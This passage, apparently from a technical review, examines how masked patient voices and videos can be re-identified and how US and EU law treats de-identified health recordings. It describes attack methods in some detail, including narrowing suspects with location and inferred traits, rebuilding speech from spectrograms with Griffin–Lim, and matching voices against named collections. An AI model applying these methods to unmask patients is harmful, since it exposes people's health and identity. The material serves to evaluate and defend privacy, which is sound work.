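| Voice and small census area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 |
| Voice, small area, and that the person lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 |

The luck column hardly changes, so the smaller groups alone did not raise the result. The masked voice was almost useless for picking one person out of 12,800, but it helped considerably in a group of 24. Location mattered most when there was little speech to compare. With 30 recordings of each target and 3,200 candidates, the attacker reached 0.95 from the voice alone. The result rose even when the attacker knew the locations of only 10% of the speakers.

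The effect probably looks larger than it usually would because B1, the masker used, gave almost no protection against the adapted attacker in the 2024 challenge and left much of the original voice to exploit. An attacker whose recogniser had not adapted to B1 gained much less from the same location and household details, going from 0.343 to 0.395. The score also counts any rule that fits exactly one person, which matters for the legal tests but does not mean the attacker can correctly name the speaker.

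### Profiles built from inferred traits

An attacker may be able to infer a speaker's sex, rough age and accent from the masked voice. On a ward with thirty patients, those facts might leave two or three candidates before anyone compares voices.

Sex is particularly hard to hide. In the NIST follow-up, Seo and colleagues measured how often software gave a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. It did so 97% of the time for clear speech and 96% after SHADOW, even though SHADOW's EER was 45%. Only PHORTRESS and the baseline brought the figure close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accent also survived some of the masking, especially with VOXLET. The software was poor at telling age even from clear speech, so its failure on masked speech is weak evidence that the maskers hide age.

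*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) tested how well a few traits identify a person. It described 72 celebrities by gender, three age bands, 29 accents and six types of profession. The combination was unique for 39% of them. In a larger group, a smaller share of people would be unique, but a handful of broad traits can still greatly narrow an attacker's search.

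They then trained software to infer the four traits from clear speech, applied it to one masked recording of each person, and looked for someone with exactly the same profile. The attack failed 58–82% of the time, depending on the masker and the reference profiles, compared with 98.6% for guessing.

The lower end of that range, 58%, is doubtful. It is the figure for B5 with the celebrities' true traits as reference, and it means the attack succeeded 42% of the time. But an exact match needs all four traits to be right, and the software got the age band right in only 36% of B5's recordings, so the attack should have succeeded in at most 36% of them. The calculation may leave out recordings whose profile matched nobody.

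When the reference profiles were inferred from clear speech, the attack failed 71–82% of the time. A wrong guess does not always protect the speaker in this setup, because if the software mistakes a 40-year-old for a 65-year-old in both the clear and the masked recording, the shared mistake still links the two recordings.

The attackers in this test had not adapted to the masking, and the software judged gender correctly only 53% of the time on B5. Tsaprazlis and colleagues instead trained their classifiers on B5's output and report that these recovered gender and accent almost perfectly. Adaptation is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that they masked each recording with substitute voices chosen for particular traits, so the classifiers may have recognised the substitute's gender and accent rather than anything left of the original speaker's voice.

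## Sharing health recordings: spectrograms, access rules and the legal tests

Masking a voice can hide signs of illness as well as the speaker's identity, so health researchers often leave recordings unmasked and limit what they release or who can have it. Bridge2AI-Voice, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, gives researchers spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time, and restricts access to the audio more tightly.

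*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes the current adult release, which covers 48,226 recordings of 1,370 people in the United States and Canada. Many of these people have voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders. The table shows who can access which data.

| Material | Access |
|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and summary measurements | Approved users who sign an agreement |
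| Spectrograms and transcripts of set tasks, such as reading a passage | Approved users who sign an agreement |
| Spectrograms and transcripts of free speech | Withheld until further review |
| Speaker embeddings | Withheld |
| Original sound | Access committee, with sign-off from the user's institution |

Bridge2AI-Voice considers the released material low risk but speaker embeddings highly identifying. Unscripted speech needs more review because people may mention names or places. *Bridge2AI Raw Audio Data Access* (2025) gives participants' privacy as the reason for restricting access to the raw audio.

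*Bridge2AI-Voice Pediatric Dataset* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes the children's release, which covers 656 participants aged 2 to 17. The project included spectrograms of free speech only after someone had listened to every recording. One child who had appeared in the previous version had answers on forms that carried a high risk of re-identification. The project withdrew that child, but this does not erase the copies that researchers have already downloaded.

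### What a spectrogram keeps

To make a spectrogram, software cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. If $x$ is the sound, the value in row $k$ and column $m$ is

$$S(k,m)=\left|\sum_{n=0}^{399}w(n)\,x(n+mH)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/400}\right|^2$$

where $w$ sets how much each point in the window counts and $H$ is the step from one window to the next. Bridge2AI-Voice uses 16,000 points of sound per second and windows of 400 points, or 25 milliseconds. This gives 201 rows, spaced 40 Hz apart.

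A window lasting $T$ seconds can separate frequencies about $1/T$ apart, which is 40 Hz here. A longer window would show pitch more finely but smear quick events, such as the burst of air in a "p".

The squared absolute value in the formula discards the phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. An attacker can often estimate it, because overlapping windows contain some of the same sound and only certain phases fit them all. The Griffin–Lim method starts with random phases, turns the spectrogram into sound and computes a new spectrogram from that sound. It keeps the new phases, restores the published strengths and repeats.

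To make speakers harder to identify, the project deletes every second column of the spectrogram, which doubles the step between columns from 10 to 20 milliseconds. This cuts the number of values for each second of sound from 20,100 to 10,050. That is fewer than the 16,000 samples in each second of the original recording, so many different sounds could produce the same thinned spectrogram.

However, the remaining windows are 25 milliseconds long and start every 20 milliseconds, so they leave no gaps. Speech also changes little in 10 milliseconds. A neural network trained on other people's speech could plausibly fill in the missing columns and produce a voice close to the original, although it would invent some of the detail.

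An attacker may be able to identify a speaker from a spectrogram without rebuilding the sound. In *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024), the speaker recogniser used Mel spectrograms, which group frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing. With 40 bands, fewer than the 60 that Bridge2AI-Voice releases, its equal error rate (EER) on patients' unmasked voices was between 1.8% and 7.0%, depending on the disorder.

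The same researchers turned unaltered Mel spectrograms back into sound and tested the result. The EER rose to 7.5% for people with dysarthria, a loss of muscle control that slurs speech, and to 23.5% for children with a cleft lip or palate. The network that rebuilt the sound was trained on healthy English speakers, so one trained on German patients like those in the test might have preserved more of each voice.

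Both tests used a 10-millisecond step, and Bensoussan and colleagues report no test of speaker recognition on the thinned version. The thinning should stop some ready-made tools, but it is unlikely to do much against an adapted attacker, who can thin other recordings in the same way and train on them.

The release also includes timing information that the project has not thinned. One file contains estimates, made 100 times a second, of which speech sound the person is making, and another gives the start and end of each word. The attack on B3 showed that the lengths of speech sounds can identify a speaker when there are several recordings, and Bridge2AI-Voice has about 35 per person. Its set tasks reveal less through word choice than audiobooks do, but they don't hide a person's speech rhythm.

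### How many voices the attacker has to search

In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attacker could identify speakers from unmasked recordings, with no other information about them. The attacker has a large collection of named voices, perhaps from the internet, and tries to match them to as many people as possible in a shared dataset.

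The first tests used celebrity interviews. Each test compared 150 to 1,000 unnamed speakers with 1,000 to 7,205 named ones, and only five people were in both groups. The number of comparisons is the product of the two group sizes. In the smallest test, about 98% of matches were right (0.02 wrong matches for every correct one). At six million comparisons, only about 41% were right (1.41 wrong for every correct one).

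Wiepert and colleagues found that the attacker identified about two of the five people at every search size, but larger searches also returned more wrong names. They conclude that the practical risk is small when the search is large, and suggest sharing bigger datasets. However, an attacker might rule out some of the wrong names by checking ages or home towns.

The risk is greater when there are few candidates. The recogniser made about one wrong match in 2.4 million comparisons, so a colleague comparing the hospital's patient with the thirty people on her ward would almost never get a wrong match. If the recogniser again identified 40% of people, she would have a 40% chance of getting a name, and she could trust it. These rates come from celebrities whose voices had helped to train the recogniser, so it may be less accurate on patients.

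The researchers then used recordings of 941 patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The attacker had 500 named voices and 55 unnamed ones, again with five people appearing in both groups. The table shows the number of wrong matches for each correct one.

| Unnamed recording | Named recordings are sentences | Named recordings are of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | 0.54 | 0.54 |
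| Single words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh", repeated | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| A passage read aloud | 1.09 | – |
| One syllable, repeated quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| A long "aah" | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A recording of someone saying a long "aah" was almost impossible to match with the same person's ordinary speech, but among the easiest to match with another of their "aahs". Wiepert and colleagues therefore suggest that such recordings are safer to share as long as there is no public collection of them labelled with speakers' names. Such a collection could still appear after a hospital has shared its files.

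Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *CANDOR*, repeated the method on three collections that each contain one patient. Against about 2,300 other speakers, at most 14% of matches were right for two of the patients, but 82% were right for the third. Because each collection has only one patient, the researchers could not tell whether the voice or the recording equipment caused the higher rate.

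Muller and colleagues see a greater danger in how researchers describe such collections. If a paper names the country, condition, hospital and date, anyone with the hospital's patient list may be able to identify a participant without matching voices. In their own description, they kept only the language and type of illness.

### Masking speech without hiding the illness

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested whether masking could protect patients' identities without undermining diagnosis. They masked recordings of 2,742 German speakers with the McAdams method, which shifts the resonances of the voice. For each disorder, they trained software on either unmasked or masked speech to tell patients from healthy people. The table gives the results as percentages.

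| Disorder | EER, clear | EER, masked | EER, masked, adapted attacker | Diagnosis correct, clear | Diagnosis correct, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (muscle control) | 1.8 | 36.6 | 7.1 | 93.8 | 90.7 |
| Dysglossia (damage to the mouth or tongue) | 1.8 | 34.3 | 8.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 |
| Dysphonia (vocal folds) | 2.2 | 38.9 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| Cleft lip and palate | 7.0 | 32.2 | 12.0 | 91.0 | 91.1 |

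The researchers judge the protection sufficient for the whole dataset because an attacker would have to check about 898 candidates by hand. That figure is based on the unadapted attacker. For the 78 people with dysphonia, they calculate 30 candidates, but with the adapted attacker's error rate there would be only about eight.

The diagnostic results may also be too favourable. The healthy adults were 24 years old on average, while the patients with the three adult disorders averaged about 60. Software could score well by telling young voices from old ones, and masking might leave signs of age intact. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully balance the ages. In Spanish recordings of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people of similar age, their measure of the surviving signs of disease, a correlation, fell from 0.71 to 0.42.

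A clinician's judgement is better evidence. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues, 2025), a voice specialist with 35 years' experience rated the severity of each patient's disorder in clear and masked recordings, without being told which were masked. The ratings agreed closely for dysarthria, dysglossia and dysphonia, and none in those groups differed by more than one grade on a four-point scale. But only one specialist rated the recordings, and attackers who adapt to this type of masking can largely defeat it. Ten listeners also rated the quality of the masked speech at 49 out of 100, compared with 79 for the originals.

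Stronger masking can remove the signs of disease from speech. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) compared two masking methods, training both the attacker and the diagnostic software on masked speech. The first, kNN-VC, builds the new voice from similar slices of someone else's speech, like T8-2 in the 2024 challenge. The second has a synthetic voice read out a transcript, like T8-1. Detection scores combine the share of patients the software finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The EERs are for the patients.

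| Recordings | Detection, clear | Detection, kNN-VC | EER, kNN-VC | Detection, synthetic voice | EER, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, sentences | 79 | 76 | 21.2 | 53 | 38.4 |
| Colombia, free speech | 80 | 74 | 10.2 | 49 | 30.3 |
| Spain, sentences | 86 | 82 | 24.7 | 64 | 58.5 |
| Spain, free speech | 85 | 78 | 16.6 | 59 | 51.2 |

kNN-VC kept most of the signs of Parkinson's but protected people poorly, especially when they spoke freely, as the hospital's patient does. The synthetic voice hid people much better and lost most of the signs. kNN-VC preserved the length of pauses, which helps to reveal the disease but can also help to identify a speaker. It smoothed out much of the pitch variation, probably including tremors.

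Diagnostic software trained only on unmasked recordings also performed worse on masked speech. When Franzreb and colleagues tested it on speech masked with kNN-VC, detection scores fell to between 54 and 70. A hospital that shares masked recordings may therefore have to retrain its diagnostic tools.

### Clinical signs in video

Hiding a face does little to reduce a video's diagnostic value when the signs of illness are elsewhere. *Open video data sharing in developmental science and clinical practice* tested face blurring on videos of infants, whose movements can reveal neurological problems, and found that it did not reduce the accuracy of either human assessors or software. However, the children's movements and everything else in the room remain visible.

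Some conditions show in the face. Parkinson's disease, for example, can reduce facial expression, so a substitute face has to reproduce small movements accurately. Cao and colleagues list a face-swapping method, FaceMotionPreserve, whose developers used a Parkinson's dataset to test whether medical information survived the swap.

Other tests check only whether broad facial expressions survive face replacement. *How Can Research on Artificial Empathy Be Enhanced by Applying Deepfakes?* describes replacing faces in videos of 327 dermatology patients and running emotion-recognition software before and after. Matching results would not necessarily mean that the videos kept details a doctor might need, such as a drooping eyelid or how often someone blinks.

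A hospital can avoid the problem by taking measurements from the original video before sharing anything. *SecurePose* (Bajpai and Aravamuthan, 2026) presents software that blurs faces and extracts body movements from clinic videos, and reports tests on 116 children with cerebral palsy. Movement data can still identify people, as the tests on stick figures showed.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share health information without the patient's permission once the hospital has de-identified it. The rule allows two methods of de-identification.

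The first is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, dates more exact than a year, most locations smaller than a state, full-face photographs, "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. Under government guidance, knowing about published re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

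The rule does not define a voice print, so whether a spectrogram counts as one is open to argument. Bridge2AI-Voice says it removed the listed identifiers, and it releases spectrograms but withholds speaker embeddings. That fits a narrow reading in which a voice print is a template computed to recognise someone. But the term became popular in the 1960s as a name for spectrograms, which the engineer Lawrence Kersta used to identify speakers.

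The second way avoids that argument by requiring a qualified expert to determine, and document, that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the information, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no maximum percentage. Wiepert and colleagues suggest that unmasked speech could qualify this way if the expert finds the risk low enough.

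### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, which explains this definition, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data or another person could identify them by any means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account factors such as cost, time and available technology. If no one can be identified by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

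In 2014 a group of European data protection authorities named three risks to check. Šterns and colleagues show how experiments on masked voices can measure the first two:

- **Singling out** means isolating one person's records in a dataset. Researchers can test it by comparing masked recordings with each other, to see whether an attacker can pick out all those from one speaker.
- **Linkability** means connecting records about the same person. A test can compare masked speech with clear speech from another source, such as social media.
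- **Inference** means deducing something about a person, such as age or accent. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026), in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?*, warn that this can also lead to singling out.

*Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) turns the first two into numerical measures to use instead of the EER. No EER, however high, is enough to show that a recording is legally anonymous.

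A recording may also be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked a bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key.

The court decided that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. The data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people it relates to. But the Board could identify the people, so when it collected their comments, it had to tell them who might receive their data. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

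In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the court's ruling. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

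### One masked interview under both laws

Suppose the hospital replaces its patient's face and body in the film, masks her voice with B5 and cuts out the names of her street and employer, but keeps the original. It could send the masked version to a university laboratory under a contract or publish it online.

Under HIPAA's list, the altered face is unlikely to be a problem, but the hospital would have to decide whether the masked voice still contains a voice print or another unique characteristic. An expert could approve the transfer to the laboratory more easily than publication, because the anticipated recipients would be a few researchers who had promised not to identify her. If the recording were published online, the recipients would include the colleague who knows which ward she was on. B5's EER of about 21% against the 2026 attacker would then make it hard to call the risk of identification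 very small.

Under the GDPR, the interview remains personal data for the hospital, which has the original film and knows her name. Whether it is also personal data for the laboratory depends on whether the laboratory could reasonably identify her. A laboratory with no other recordings of her and no access to the hospital's records has a good case that the interview is anonymous in its hands.

That case is weaker than the one for the comments in *EDPS v SRB*, because a random code reveals nothing about a person without the key, whereas a masked voice may match a video on social media. It would be weaker still if the laboratory received ten interviews with the same patient. If the hospital published the interview, anyone with recordings of her could try to match it, so calling it anonymous would be hard to defend.

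### Altering the recording or restricting access

Wiepert and colleagues point out that the risk depends on whether anyone attempts an attack as well as on whether it would work:

$$P(\text{re-identified})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

Masking lowers the second factor, and access rules lower the first. The *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, written for an earlier version of the dataset, bans attempts to identify or contact participants. Researchers may not share the data with outsiders who have not signed their own agreement. They must report any breach immediately and destroy the data when they have finished with it or when the project asks.

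These rules keep the sound useful where masking would remove the symptoms. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, one company founder said in an interview that altering a patient's voice would make it useless. The rules also let the project respond to a new attack by asking researchers to delete their copies, whereas nobody can recall a file from the open internet.

These agreements bind only the people who sign them, so they do not stop a thief. A researcher who secretly matches voices on a private computer is also unlikely to be caught. Masking still gives some protection in both cases.

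Restrictions also slow research. Of the 31 collections of dysarthric speech that Muller and colleagues gathered, nine had open licences, and these held only 8% of the hours of patients' speech. The open share rises to 31% if one large restricted collection is excluded.

A project can both mask voices and require a user agreement when its research does not depend on the exact sound of the voice. *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026) combines speech with recordings of brain and muscle activity. Its creators replaced every speaker's voice with an invented one, tested the masking against an attacker who knew the method, and still required users to sign an agreement not to identify anyone.
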